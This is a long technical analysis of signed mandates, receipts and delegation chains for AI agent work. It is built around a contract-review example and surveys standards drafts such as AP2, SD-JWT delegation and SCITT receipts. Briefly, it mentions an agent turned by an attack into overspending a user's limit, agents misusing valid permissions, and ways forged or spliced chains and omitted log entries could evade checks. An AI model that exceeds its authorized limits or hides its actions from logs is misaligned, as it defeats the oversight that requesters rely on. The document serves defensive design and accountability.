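The contracts contain 52 automatic-renewal clauses, each in a different contract. The vendor found 37 of them (71%) and missed 15. If each of those 15 contracts renews for a year at €3,000, the mistake costs the company €45,000, which is 25 times the vendor's fee.

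The file may still look good to the manager. Of the 400 rows, 385 (96%) are correct. If she reviews only the 37 reported clauses, she will find nothing wrong, because all the mistakes are among the 363 contracts marked "no".

Language models do miss clauses in this way. Liu and colleagues asked 19 models 41 kinds of question about 102 real contracts and measured how often each model reported no relevant clause when the contract had one. The rate was between 1.1% and 7.2% for four proprietary models from mid-2025, and reached 30.6% for the worst open-source model. These figures leave out cases where a model quoted only part of the clause. Newer models may well do better, but the vendor in the example could run a small model on its own server to keep the contracts in the EU, and might miss more clauses as a result. Liu and colleagues note that duties of confidentiality give law firms a similar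 interest in open-source models that they can run on their own computers.

Some related tasks were even harder. Liu and colleagues give results by clause type for two of the models, and both scored close to zero on the notice period needed to stop a renewal. The company will also need to know that period to cancel in time.

The company could set a minimum share of clauses that the vendor must find. On its own, this would encourage the vendor to report anything that might be a renewal clause. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) measured this kind of over-reporting in an older model on the same 102 contracts. The model found 82.2% of the passages that human annotators had marked, but it also gave answers to 45.4% of the questions that had no answer in the contract. Nearly two-thirds of the 30,464 passages it returned were for such questions. The company's terms should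 therefore also limit the number of false findings.

Neither limit helps unless somebody can estimate how many clauses the vendor missed. The company has at least three ways to do this:

- **Reread a sample.** The manager can reread some of the 363 contracts marked "no", chosen at random. With 20 contracts, she has a 58% chance of finding at least one of the 15 mistakes. She needs 65 contracts for a 95% chance.
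- **Include known answers.** The company can choose ten contracts whose renewal clauses its lawyers have already found and include them among the 400. If the vendor's system finds 71% of clauses and its misses are independent, it has only about a 3% chance of finding all ten. Software can score these rows on delivery, so a matter of judgment becomes partly mechanical. The company should put a salted hash of the ten answers in the mandate, so that the vendor can't later accuse it of changing them.
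- **Hire a second reviewer.** Another vendor could review the same contracts, and the manager could examine every disagreement. This roughly doubles the cost, and two vendors that use the same language model may miss the same clauses.

The known answers seem the best value for regular work, provided that the ten contracts resemble the rest. If the clauses in those ten all have standard headings but clauses in the other contracts appear in unusual places, the vendor could get all ten right and still miss many clauses in the rest.

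### A delivery receipt and an approval receipt

The mandate receipt dates from Monday, when the vendor accepted the order, so it can't identify a file finished on Friday. The vendor could withhold the receipt until Friday, but the company would have no proof of acceptance in the meantime. Under AP2's rules, the company's agent also could not use the same mandate to approach another vendor. The company and the vendor therefore need two more records, which AP2 doesn't define.

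The vendor signs a delivery receipt when it sends the file, and the company's file server countersigns when the file arrives:

```json
{
  "type": "com.example.delivery_receipt.1",
  "order": "hash of the mandate receipt",
  "output_digest": "Zp6uLc3W",
  "received_at": "2026-12-04T11:42:00Z",
  "mechanical_checks": "passed"
}
```

A requester might refuse to acknowledge work that it dislikes. The company can reduce that risk by having ordinary code countersign every file that arrives, regardless of its quality. If the file had only 399 rows, the code would still countersign it but record the failed check. The vendor can't force the company to run this code, so the terms of the order should require it.

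The contracts manager signs an approval receipt after she has reviewed the work:

```json
{
  "type": "com.example.approval_receipt.1",
  "delivery": "hash of the delivery receipt",
  "output_digest": "Zp6uLc3W",
  "decision": "approved",
  "checked": "All 37 reported clauses. None of the contracts marked no."
}
```

The manager has to sign with the key named in the open mandate. If the company's agent signed "approved" with its own key, the vendor's software should reject the receipt. The `checked` field is optional but useful, because it separates what the manager examined from what she took on trust.

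| Disputed point | Delivery receipt | Approval receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the file arrived on time | Settles it, if both sides accept the server's clock | Adds nothing |
| Which file the vendor delivered | Settles it, if someone has kept the file | Confirms it |
| Whether an authorized person approved the file | Adds nothing | Settles it, unless someone else used her key |
| Whether the 37 findings are correct | Identifies the file to examine | Shows that she accepted them |
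| Whether clauses are missing | Identifies the file to examine | Shows whether she looked for any |
| Whether the contracts stayed in the EU | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |

Suppose the company discovers the 15 missing clauses in March. The delivery receipt prevents the vendor from substituting a better file and claiming that it was the original. An arbitrator could give the file and the contracts to a lawyer, who would count the omissions. The approval receipt helps the vendor because it shows that the manager approved the file, but it also shows that she never reviewed the contracts marked "no". The terms of the order and the applicable law determine whether her approval ends the vendor's responsibility for mistakes she didn't look for.

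*Intelligent AI Delegation* gives verification more weight, describing it as the event that turns a provisional result into a "settled fact", closes the task and provides the basis for payment. That is reasonable for software that has to pass a set of tests. In the contract review, the manager's approval could release the €1,800, but the company would be wrong to treat the 363 "no" answers as settled. It could hold back part of the fee for a few months, or the vendor could agree to correct omissions free of charge during that time.

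### Systems that don't ask for a mandate

A mandate limits what an agent can do only where a verifier requires it. Suppose the company stores 9,000 contracts on one server and gives the vendor's agent a password to download the 400 in the order. If the server checks only the password, the agent can read all 9,000. The signed list of 400 digests would not stop the agent from taking files outside the order, but it would help prove afterwards that the agent had done so, if the server kept reliable logs.

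The open mandate in this example could not stop it anyway, because its `cnf` field names the company's agent, not the vendor's. The company would have to issue the vendor's agent a separate mandate with permission to read those 400 files until Friday evening. The server would have to require that mandate and check each requested file against the manifest. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends limiting access this way for high-risk work, to the operations a task needs and the time it takes.

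The company can set up its own server this way because it controls it. It can't do the same for the vendor's email system, or for the other websites and databases that the vendor's agent can reach. Those systems will keep accepting a password or an open connection until their owners require a mandate.

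## Passing the task on to a subcontracting agent

Suppose the vendor's agent finds on Monday afternoon that it can't finish all 400 contracts by Friday. It keeps 250 and passes the other 150 to a second company's agent for €600.

The simplest way to subcontract is for the vendor to place a new order under its own authority. The subcontractor then deals only with the vendor, and the customer's mandate isn't used. But the subcontractor may need to show that its work traces back to the contracts manager, for example because the company pays for the work directly or because the company's server releases the 150 files only to agents with a mandate. In that case, the vendor's agent has to pass on some of the authority it received.

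According to the AP2 specification, one shopping agent could conceptually delegate a mandate to another, but this is outside the scope of version 0.2. The signature format AP2 relies on already supports longer delegation chains.

### How each signature names the next key

An ordinary SD-JWT with key binding ends with the holder's signature. Oliver (2026), in *Delegate SD-JWT*, lets that final signature cover new content, which can include another party's public key. That party can then sign the next link. AP2's sneaker purchase is already a short chain of this kind, from the open mandate to the closed one. The contract review would need one more link:

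| Link | Signer | Key it names | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mandate | The contracts manager | The company agent's | The limits she approved |
| Second open mandate | The company's agent | The vendor agent's | Narrower limits for a subcontract |
| Closed mandate | The vendor's agent | None | The subcontractor's signed statement of work |

The vendor's agent can't create this chain alone. The closed mandate it received on Monday names no key, so nobody can extend it. The company's agent has to sign a separate open mandate that names the vendor agent's key.

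The subcontractor is the last verifier. Under Oliver's draft and AP2's rules, its software has to do the following:

1. Split the chain into links, and check the first signature against a key it already trusts.
2. Check each later signature with the key named in the link before it.
3. Hash each link and compare the result with the hash in the next one.
4. Confirm that each later link reveals exactly one mandate.
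5. Test the closed mandate against the terms of both open mandates.

The first step may be hardest in practice, because the subcontractor may never have dealt with the company. The vendor could vouch for the manager's key, but then the subcontractor would again be relying on the vendor's word.

The second and third steps are both needed. Oliver warns that a dishonest party can mix parts of different chains if a verifier skips the hashes. Suppose the manager signed a €10,000 mandate last week and the €2,000 one today, and both name the same agent key. The vendor could attach today's second link to last week's mandate. The signature would still match the key, so only the hash check would reveal the switch.

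The draft is also inconsistent about the label for a delegated link, defining it as `kb+sd-jwt` but requiring `kb-sd-jwt` in its verification steps. AP2's sneaker mandates use the plus sign, so software that followed those steps exactly would reject them.

Oliver, who works at Google, submitted the draft as an individual in April 2026. It was set to expire on 23 October, and no IETF group had adopted it. Others are working on the same problem for OAuth, the standard behind many of the access tokens programs use to log in to each other's services. *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) points out that OAuth's existing token exchange method does not define a verifiable history across several handovers, and proposes a field to hold one.

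Cancelling a chain is difficult too. If the company dismisses the vendor on Monday evening, the subcontractor can still receive a chain in which every signature is valid. A bank can publish a list of withdrawn credentials, but Oliver concedes that an individual holder can't easily notify every verifier, and suggests short expiry times. The manager's mandate expires on Tuesday morning, which limits this risk but also stops the vendor from using it to subcontract on Wednesday, when the vendor may know better how far behind it is.

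### Which limits carry forward

AP2 requires a verifier to check the final closed mandate against the constraints in every open mandate. A later link can therefore tighten a limit but can't loosen it. If the company's agent wrongly wrote €3,000 in the second open mandate, a €2,500 subcontract would meet that limit but still fail the manager's €2,000 limit.

This works only if nobody can hide a limit along the way, so a price limit should never be in a field that the vendor can leave out.

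The subcontractor also has to see the limits to check them, so it learns who the vendor's customer is and that the customer was willing to pay €2,000 for the whole job. Many vendors would rather keep both facts private, which is another reason to place a separate order.

The larger problem is that the manager's mandate describes the whole job, and a subcontract covers only part of it. Here is how her terms from the previous section would apply to the 150 contracts:

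| Manager's mandate | Subcontract | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performer is `vendor.example` | A different company | Fail |
| Digest of the list of 400 files | Digest of a list of 150 files | Fail |
| Output has 400 rows | 150 rows | Fail |
| The contracts manager approves the work | The vendor's own reviewer approves it | Fail |
| At most €2,000 | €600 | Pass |
| Finished by Friday, 17:00 UTC | Finished by Thursday, 17:00 UTC | Pass |
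| Processed in the EU | Processed in the EU | Pass |

The failure on the performer is useful because the manager never agreed to have another company perform the task. The other failures would block a subcontract even if she wanted one.

AP2's rule for line items has the same limitation. The cart has to contain everything on the user's list, and AP2 notes that the rule doesn't support splitting one open Checkout Mandate across several checkouts. An agent that has to buy shoes and socks can't use one mandate to buy them from different shops. AP2 leaves such splitting to future constraints, whose designers would have to prevent duplicate orders.

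If the manager knows in advance how the work will be divided, she can approve one mandate for 250 contracts and another for 150. Otherwise the mandate needs a constraint that accepts part of the list. With such a constraint, the second open mandate might look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "com.example.contract_review.open.2",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "com.example.performers", "allowed": ["second.example"]},
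    {"type": "com.example.input_subset", "manifest": "Qm4xT9aL", "max_files": 150},
    {"type": "com.example.price", "currency": "EUR", "max_cents": 60000},
    {"type": "com.example.further_delegation", "allowed": false}
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": "the vendor agent's public key"},
  "sd_hash": "hash of the manager's open mandate"
}
```

The manager's own mandate would have to use the same kind of subset constraint and include the second company in its list of performers.

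Accepting part of the list makes new errors possible. The vendor could send the same 50 contracts to two performers, and each order would pass. It could also keep 250 and pass on only 149, leaving one that nobody reads. The company would notice the gap on delivery, when it counted 399 rows instead of 400. It wouldn't see duplicated work in the finished file, though it might notice it on the bill.

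### Two subcontracts under one €2,000 limit

Now suppose the company has agreed to pay subcontractors directly, up to €2,000 in total, and the vendor's agent signs two subcontracts of €1,200 with different performers. Each performer sees that €1,200 is below the €2,000 limit and accepts. Together the subcontracts cost €2,400, which is €400 over the limit.

Neither performer made a mistake. The limit applies to a total, and each performer saw only one part of it. They may be unable to tell that another subcontract exists, because Oliver's format allows one signature to cover several mandates and each recipient sees only its own. AP2's rule against using a mandate twice would forbid the second subcontract, but the rule works only if the vendor's agent obeys it.

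For payments, the parties can usually find someone who sees both amounts. If both performers are paid through the same credentials provider, that provider applies the budget constraint in AP2's *Payment Mandate* by recording €1,200 after the first payment and rejecting the second. The constraint that ties a payment to a checkout also covers checkouts further down a chain, so the budget limit could apply to a subcontract too.

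But when work is paid for on delivery, checking the total of past payments catches overspending too late. The credentials provider would reject the second payment on Friday, after the performer had done the work. *Get a mandate's remaining budget*, from the developer documentation of the payment company Dakota, describes a similar problem with scheduled payments. Without a check in advance, the customer learns that a payment is over budget only when it fails on its due date. Dakota therefore reports how much has been spent, how much is set aside for scheduled payments and how much is left, both for each payee and for all payees together.

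A task chain would need a register that sets money aside when the parties sign a subcontract. The company could run it as follows:

1. The first performer sends the register the hash of its closed mandate and asks for €1,200.
2. The register has €2,000 available, so it sets aside €1,200 and signs a reservation that includes the hash.
3. The second performer asks for €1,200.
4. The register has only €800 left and refuses, so the performer turns down the work.

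The register must handle requests one at a time, or two that arrive together could both succeed. It must also release the reserved money if a subcontract does not go ahead. The manager's mandate should require a reservation as a constraint, since a performer whose software doesn't recognize the constraint must then reject the order. A careless performer might skip the check anyway, so the company's terms should say that the company won't pay for a subcontract without a reservation.

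A register can also fail. *Cedulon* (2026), a draft design for controlling agents' payments, sends every payment through a central decision point and refuses it if that point can't be reached. Refusing is the safer choice for money, but an outage on Monday afternoon could leave 150 contracts waiting as the deadline approaches.

The company can avoid a register by dividing the limit in advance, for instance into two mandates of €1,000 each. This is easy to check but can leave some of the budget unusable. Quotes of €1,200 and €700 would fit within €2,000, but the first would exceed its €1,000 limit. The company must divide the limit itself, because a dishonest vendor could hand out shares that add up to more than the total.

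For most jobs, the original fixed price seems better than either method. The vendor promised to do the whole review for €1,800. If it spends €2,400 on subcontractors, it loses €600 and the company still pays €1,800.

A fixed price doesn't help with limits on things other than money. Suppose the manager allows at most two outside companies to see the contracts. If the vendor and two subcontractors each receive some, the limit is broken, and refusing to pay can't undo the disclosure. The company would have to count the recipients before releasing the contracts, which it can do if the contracts are on its own server.

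### Who holds the receipts

Under AP2's general model, the verifier returns its receipt to the agent that presented the mandate. The subcontractor's receipt therefore goes to the vendor. With the delivery and approval receipts from the previous section added at each step, the records would be divided as follows:

| Record | Company | Vendor | Subcontractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's order and the vendor's acceptance | Yes | Yes | No |
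| Delivery and approval of all 400 rows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vendor's order and the subcontractor's acceptance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery and approval of the 150 rows | No | Yes | Yes |

The subcontractor sees the open mandates if the vendor uses a chain. But the company receives only a 400-row file with the vendor's signature, and may not know that anyone else worked on it.

Getting the subcontractor's acceptance later might not be enough either, because an AP2 receipt contains only the hash of the last record in the chain. To connect the receipt to the manager's mandate, the company also needs the closed mandate and the link before it, both in their original form.

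A Payment Receipt goes to the shopping agent and the credentials provider, and to the card network if it takes part. If the company behind the shopping agent disappears, at least one other party still has evidence of the payment. A task chain has no such third party unless the companies appoint one.

Suppose the company discovers the 15 missing renewal clauses in March and the vendor refuses to say who reviewed those contracts. The company can still prove what the vendor delivered, which is enough for a claim against the vendor, but it can't prove that a subcontractor received the confidential files, where that subcontractor processed them, or what it reported back.

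If the vendor has gone out of business, the company's claim may be worth little and the vendor's servers may be gone. The subcontractor should still have its own copies. It will probably produce them if they help its case, for instance if it found a clause that the vendor lost while merging the two files. If the subcontractor missed the clause, it has good reason to withhold them.

The company can reduce this risk by demanding the records on Friday, before it pays. Its file server could require a signed source file for every row, so a delivery of 400 rows would include the subcontractor's receipt for 150 of them. The vendor could hide the price it paid if the format allowed it. A hash of the subcontractor's receipt would not be enough if everyone lost the receipt itself.

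### An error in the 150 contracts

If nine of the 15 missed clauses were in the subcontractor's share, they cost the company €27,000 at €3,000 each, and the six in the vendor's share cost another €18,000.

A company that subcontracts work generally remains responsible to its customer, unless the customer has agreed otherwise. The vendor promised to review all 400 contracts, so it would have to answer for all 15 mistakes. It could then seek compensation from the subcontractor for the nine mistakes. The subcontractor's delivery receipt would matter mostly in that dispute, because it identifies the subcontractor's file as it was before the vendor merged it.

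The liability limits may matter more than the receipts. If the vendor and the subcontractor each limit their liability to their fees, the company can recover at most €1,800 of its €45,000 loss, and the vendor can recover at most €600 from the subcontractor.

A chain of mandates shows that the vendor's agent acted on the company's authority, so the subcontractor might argue that the company was its real customer and owes it the €600. The company might use the same chain to claim directly against the subcontractor. The signatures don't settle who the parties to the contract are, so the statement of work should specify whether the vendor is ordering for itself or on the company's behalf.

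### What the manager actually approved

The manager approved one vendor, a €2,000 limit, a deadline and processing in the EU. If her agent and the vendor's agent each sign a valid link, the subcontractor can trace its order back to her signature, even though she has never heard of the subcontractor.

How much her approval counts at that point depends on her mandate's terms for subcontracting. If it named the second company, she made the decision herself. If it allowed any firm on a list of approved reviewers, she set a standard and left the choice to the agents. If it didn't mention subcontracting, the chain shows only that she trusted her own agent, which relied on the vendor's agent.

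Constraints in AP2 are optional, so leaving one out is a risk. If the manager's mandate had left out the list of performers, nothing in it would have ruled out the second company. Oliver's draft lets a signer restrict further delegation with a visible field, but doesn't require it. I would reverse that default so that nobody could pass a mandate on unless it explicitly allowed this. Until then, the restriction should be a constraint, as in the example above, so that a verifier that follows AP2's rules can't ignore it.

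Other drafts differ on whether to involve the user again. McGuinness (2026), in *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, proposes a short-lived token with evidence of the earlier delegation, so a server can authorize the next step without making the user log in again. The token is mainly for use between services that share an identity provider, which has already identified the user. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) instead includes a consent check and a way to revoke credentials.

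Confidential contracts seem a good case for asking again, and privacy law may require it. Supplier contracts usually contain people's names and contact details. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a vendor that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's written authorization before bringing in another processor. That authorization can be general, but the vendor must then give notice of each new processor so the customer can object.

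The vendor's agent could send the manager a page with the subcontractor's name, the 150 contracts, the price and the location. If she signed it, the subcontractor would have her approval of this handover. Asking her works for one subcontract, but if the agents divided the review among 30 performers, she would probably start approving the pages without reading them.

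## Proposals for signed records of non-payment agent tasks

Several groups are working on signed records for agent work in general. Most of their proposals cover either the permission an agent had or the actions it took, and few cover what the requester and the performer agreed on. Many of the proposals are drafts by one person, with little or no use outside the author's own software.

### FIDO's plans beyond payments

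According to the FIDO Alliance's *Working Groups*, the mission of its Agentic Authentication group is to extend the passkey standards and related credentials to give agents "delegated authority" to act for users. This mission isn't limited to purchases. The group plans to support "intent-bound assertions", presumably signed statements tied to a particular instruction.

FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists three areas of work: commerce, a secure way for users to authorize an agent's actions, and a way for agents to sign in without holding the user's password. In the contract-review example, the manager could use such tools to authorize the review and to let the vendor's agent sign in to the company's file server.

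These plans could cover what the requester asked for and its authority to ask, but none of the three areas includes the performer's acceptance or delivery. At least one member, Prove Identity, called for broader standards in the FIDO Alliance's announcement, ones that carry "transaction evidence across the full lifecycle".

PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* infers from CVS Health's role as a chair that the group may move into healthcare authorizations. That is weak evidence because CVS is also a large retailer. The group's mission statement is a better guide. AP2 may also influence the general group's work, since its home page, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, says both FIDO groups will continue to standardize it. By June 2026, the alliance had described the general group's aims but apparently hadn't published a format that companies could use.

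### Permission to use files and services

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose building on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard that many websites use to identify people at login. Their design has three tokens:

- **User ID token.** The login provider signs this token, which identifies the user.
- **Agent ID token.** This describes the agent and can include its limitations.
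- **Delegation token.** The user signs this before the agent starts. It contains the agent's permissions, conditions such as an expiry time, and references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes.

The service that the agent contacts checks the tokens with the login provider. In the contract review, the company could give the vendor's agent a delegation token for the 400 contracts in the order, and the company's server would refuse requests for any others. A mandate could set the same limit, but the server's software is more likely to support OAuth already.

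The agent ID token can prevent a different kind of mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal, which treats it as able to use everything in a patient's record. The agent can't process video, so its diagnosis leaves out a specialist's recorded assessment. If the agent's token had declared this limit, the portal could have prompted a person to look at the video. A vendor's agent that can't read scanned pages could likewise declare that before accepting any contracts.

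South and colleagues recommend limiting which resources an agent can use rather than defining its tasks. Software can easily check whether a file is on a list, but not whether an action is part of "draft a financial report". The user would write the limits in ordinary language, a language model would turn them into rules, and the user would review the rules. The researchers leave the reliability of this conversion to future work, so for now the user has to catch the model's mistakes.

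Limits on resources are also easier to pass to a subcontractor. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes Biscuit, a token format in which each holder can add restrictions but can't remove any. If the company's server accepted such tokens, the vendor's agent could add "only these 150" to its token for 400 files and pass it on. The manager's mandate failed at this step in the previous section, but the token would work because permission to read 400 files includes permission to read 150 of them.

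The delegation token covers the second of the five facts for a task receipt, the requester's authority. It can also cover part of the first, what the requester asked for, if the user includes a summary of her goal in the token. It doesn't show that the vendor accepted the job or delivered anything.

*Agent Delegation Receipts* (Nelson, 2026), a single-author draft, relies more on the user's own signature. It requires a user-signed authorization before every agent action and a record of that authorization in a tamper-evident log. This is meant to reveal any difference between what the user authorized and what the agent's operator later told it to do. It would have helped the user in the earlier attack, whose agent turned a $50 camera limit into an $80 mandate, if she had signed the $50 limit first. But users who have to sign often may stop reading what they sign. The June 2026 version of the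 draft expires on 15 December.

Neither design can prove what the user intended, since no signature can. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this an open problem because a language model chooses the steps between the approved task and the action, and its reasoning leaves no cryptographic record.

### Signed logs of an agent's actions

An agent can misuse valid permission, so several proposals record what it did. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines what a reliable log would need. The parties first choose which actions to log, such as file writes or messages. Every such action must have an entry with the agent's identity, the action's inputs and outputs, and its position in the sequence. Nobody, including the agent's operator, should be able to deny or change an entry later without a verifier detecting it and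 finding the altered entry.

A common technique is a hash chain, in which each signed receipt includes the hash of the one before it. In the contract review, the vendor's log might have four receipts:

| Receipt | Recorded action |
|---|---|
| 1 | Downloaded 400 contracts |
| 2 | Sent 150 contracts to a subcontractor |
| 3 | Received 150 rows from the subcontractor |
| 4 | Delivered 400 rows to the company |

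If the vendor deletes receipt 2, the hash in receipt 3 no longer matches any receipt. But if it deletes receipt 4, the last one, the other three still form a valid chain. The vendor has the signing key, so it can also leave out receipt 2 and sign new versions of receipts 3 and 4. Hashes cannot reveal actions the vendor never recorded.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), a one-author draft submitted to the IETF, addresses part of this problem. SCITT is an IETF design for registering signed statements in a log that outsiders can check. The vendor could not quietly replace the chain later if each receipt had to be registered as it was created. The log's operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. Toraman acknowledges that detecting this requires monitoring, which the draft doesn't specify. The draft's sample software also doesn't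 yet produce all the fields that registration requires.

In *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, another one-author draft, Sahu (2026) claims that a verifier can detect any deletion using only the records and the signer's public key. This claim seems too strong, because the verifier would also need to know how many receipts to expect.

A receipt in Toraman's format records an action, the type of person or system behind it, and a verdict from the software that controls the agent. The issuer signs the receipt, and anyone with the right keys can check it without access to the agent or its vendor. According to the draft, a receipt doesn't prove that the agent was correct or that its inputs were true.

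Reviewers on an IETF mailing list also pointed out that the first version had combined three separate claims under "real-world outcome". If an agent sends the translated manual to a printing press, for example, the claims could be that an engineer approved the print run in advance, that the press reported finishing it, and that the warning appears in the printed copies. The revised draft separates these claims and treats none of them as proven by a receipt alone.

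The revised draft also makes a receipt with an unknown field invalid, a rule that AP2 lacks for fields within a constraint.

Other drafts record less or serve a different purpose. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a record of who decided whether an agent could use a tool, what the decision was and when it was made. This could show that the vendor's agent had access to a contract, but not that it read the contract properly. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, by the pseudonymous xkumakichi (2026), covers calls between agents as well as tool calls. Its receipts record who delegated the call, whether it succeeded and how long it took, to help agents decide whom to trust next time.

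There is a little evidence that others are reusing these formats. *An IETF profile for AI agent compliance receipts*, by Marques, describes another draft that adapts Farley's format to the EU's AI Act and DORA, the EU law on digital resilience in finance. Reuse in a second draft is still far short of companies using either one.

### Receipts from the service an agent calls

Most of these logs come from the company that runs the agent, and that company's conduct may be in question. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the party the agent deals with sign instead. Its protocol, Sello, is also one person's work.

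Suppose an outside storage service holds the company's contracts, and the vendor's agent downloads one. Sello would work as follows:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains the company's public encryption key.
2. The storage service checks the token and sends the contract.
3. The service writes a receipt with hashes of the request and the response, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the company can read it.
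4. The service signs the encrypted receipt and submits it to a public log.
5. The company uses a hash of the token to find the receipt, checks the signature and the log's proof, and decrypts the contents.

The vendor can't forge this receipt because it doesn't have the storage service's key. The log adds its own time, which helps with the earlier problem of parties setting their own clocks. But Sello allows a service to submit receipts in the background, so the log's time shows only that the receipt existed by then. For example, the log could record 17:03 for an action that happened at 16:59.

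Figuera measured the size and speed of signed receipts on a laptop, in ten runs of 1,000 receipts with a simulated log. Each receipt took up 467 bytes, and the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 to check it. At that rate, receipts for 400 downloads would take up about 187 kilobytes and less than a fifth of a second to create. The test did not include the time to send receipts to a real log over a network. Figuera argues informally, from the known properties of signatures and public logs, that tampering can be detected, but reports no attacks on the software.

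A comparison of Sello with seven similar systems lists Sello as the only one in which the receiving service signs. This may be unfair to Signet, one of the seven. In Figuera's own description, Signet has let the server that an agent calls sign receipts with its own key since version 0.4.

Missing receipts are a problem here too. An agent can use a service that doesn't issue them, and a log can return only some of the receipts it holds. The company also can't read receipts for services that the vendor's agent uses under the vendor's own token, because those are encrypted for the vendor. If the agent copied the contracts to such a service, the company might never find out.

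Sello's receipts are less independent when the service an agent calls is also the performer. If the company's agent sends the 400 contracts to the vendor for review, the vendor signs the receipt. The receipt would support the fourth fact, what the performer delivered, because it includes a hash of the output. It also includes a hash of the request, but only as the vendor received it. Because the vendor is reporting on its own work, the company has no independent confirmation.

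Services also have little reason to adopt Sello, since the extra work would mainly benefit their customers' auditors. Figuera says adoption in 2026 "is zero".

### Signed messages and approvals between agents

A signed A2A Agent Card helps a client detect tampering before it places an order. AG2 explains that someone who altered the card could send the client to a different server or remove a login requirement. The signature doesn't help prove what the agents said afterwards, because A2A itself has no signatures for messages or tasks.

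A2A extensions could provide signed records of non-payment tasks. Google's *A2A Extensions* gives the example of a structured log of an agent's actions that helps developers diagnose problems. *Signed A2A message receipts* describes how Bernstein, a software project for running agents, creates a signed receipt for every A2A message it sends or receives. Each receipt covers a hash of the message, the task's identifier and the message's place in the sequence.

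In the translation dispute, such a receipt would show which task the message "looks fine" belonged to and whether it came before or after the German file. But the receipt identifies the other agent only by a fingerprint of its key, and Bernstein's own software appears to sign the receipt. If only the translation company ran Bernstein, the manufacturer could deny having sent the message. The receipt would be much better evidence if the manufacturer's agent had also signed the message.

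*Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026), an IETF draft, specifies a signed message with a type, a stated purpose and an expiry time. Agents can send it through A2A, and the receiving agent must check the signature. The companies could define message types for an order, an acceptance, a delivery and an approval, but they would have to agree on what each type contains, because the draft specifies only the general message format. These messages would cover every fact except the requester's authority, which needs a credential from someone else.

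*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, suggests adding a field to A2A tasks that lists the evidence a performer must provide. The researchers' example asks for a signed log of software tests. For the contract review, it might look like this:

```json
"verification_policy": {
  "mode": "strict",
  "artifacts": [{
    "type": "row_and_quotation_check",
    "validator": "mcp://file-checker.example",
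    "signature_required": true
  }],
  "escrow_trigger": true
}
```

The vendor would have to turn down the job if it couldn't provide this evidence, so both sides would know that before the work began. The check would confirm that there were 400 rows and that the quotations were accurate, but it still wouldn't detect the 15 missing clauses.

After checking the work, the requester signs a credential stating that the performer completed a particular task on a given date and to a given specification. The framework calls this a "non-repudiable receipt", and it covers the fifth fact, the requester's approval. The performer has good reason to ask for the credential because it can show it to future customers. The suggested wording doesn't include a hash of the output, so the vendor could later produce a better file and claim that the company had approved that one.

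The framework also covers requesters who stay silent. The performer puts down a deposit before starting, and the work counts as successful unless the requester challenges it within a set period and puts down a matching deposit. If software can't settle the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. If the period were 30 days, the company would be too late to challenge the work, because it discovers the missing clauses in March, three months after delivery. The vendor's reputation score would fall, but the company would recover none of its €45,000 through this procedure. The companies would need a much longer period for work with hidden mistakes.

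The researchers present these protocol changes as illustrations and report no tests of them.

| Proposal | What the signature covers | Who signs, and when | Who checks | Facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | The agent's permissions | The user, before the agent starts | The service the agent uses | Authority, and possibly the request |
| Toraman | One action and the verdict on it | The issuer, usually on the agent's side, for each action | Anyone with the right keys | None directly, though it may help to show delivery |
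| Figuera | Hashes of a call's input and output | The service, after it handles the call | The agent's owner | Delivery, if the service is the performer |
| Bernstein | The hash, task and order of a message | Apparently Bernstein's software, for each message | A later reviewer | Only one side's record of the messages |
| *Confidential Agent Messaging* | A message with its purpose and expiry time | The sender, with each message | The recipient | All but authority, if the parties define the contents |
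| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | A statement that the task is complete | The requester, after checking the work | The performer and its future customers | Approval |

These proposals cover the performer's acceptance less than any other fact. *Intelligent AI Delegation* does include a signed bid with a price, an estimated duration and an expiry time. Such a bid could commit the performer to terms, much as a merchant's signed cart does, but the sample bid is not linked to a particular request.

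### Mandates, access tokens or signed logs

A developer who wants a task receipt could extend payment mandates, build on existing access tokens or start from signed logs.

The best reason to extend mandates is that they already link the requester's authority to exact terms and to the other side's signed acceptance. An access token doesn't contain those terms, and a log may record an order without showing that both sides agreed to it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also credits AP2 mandates with capping the money a requester can lose if a task fails.

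The same paper says that, for this purpose, AP2 lacks a check on the quality of the work, a way to hold payment until the work passes that check, and a way to take money back. It also warns that the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related shopping standard, might need significant changes to handle tasks that aren't purchases. The contract-review mandate shows that some of these problems can be fixed, but somebody has to write and maintain the rules for each type of work.

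Access tokens have a practical advantage because companies already use them. South and colleagues point out that OpenID Connect has well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and limiting where they work. A system based only on verifiable credentials would require developers to rebuild much of this. Access limits also work when an agent is hijacked, since the server still refuses requests for files the agent isn't permitted to access.

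However, OpenID Connect generally depends on a central login provider, which two companies may not share. Verifiable credentials let them check each other's records directly. South and colleagues therefore favour combining the two, for example by putting a verifiable credential inside an ordinary login token. This seems sensible for access to a server, but it leaves out the terms of the job.

*Provable Authority* (2026) differs from AP2 on where an agent's authority comes from. Its protocol looks up the agent in the same company record that sets the authority of human staff, and checks each time that the information is current. Like the register in the previous section, it sets aside part of any spending limit in advance, then issues a single-use credential. It could also stop new subcontracts as soon as the company dismissed its vendor, but the subcontractor's software would have to rely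 on the company's system, which would need to be online.

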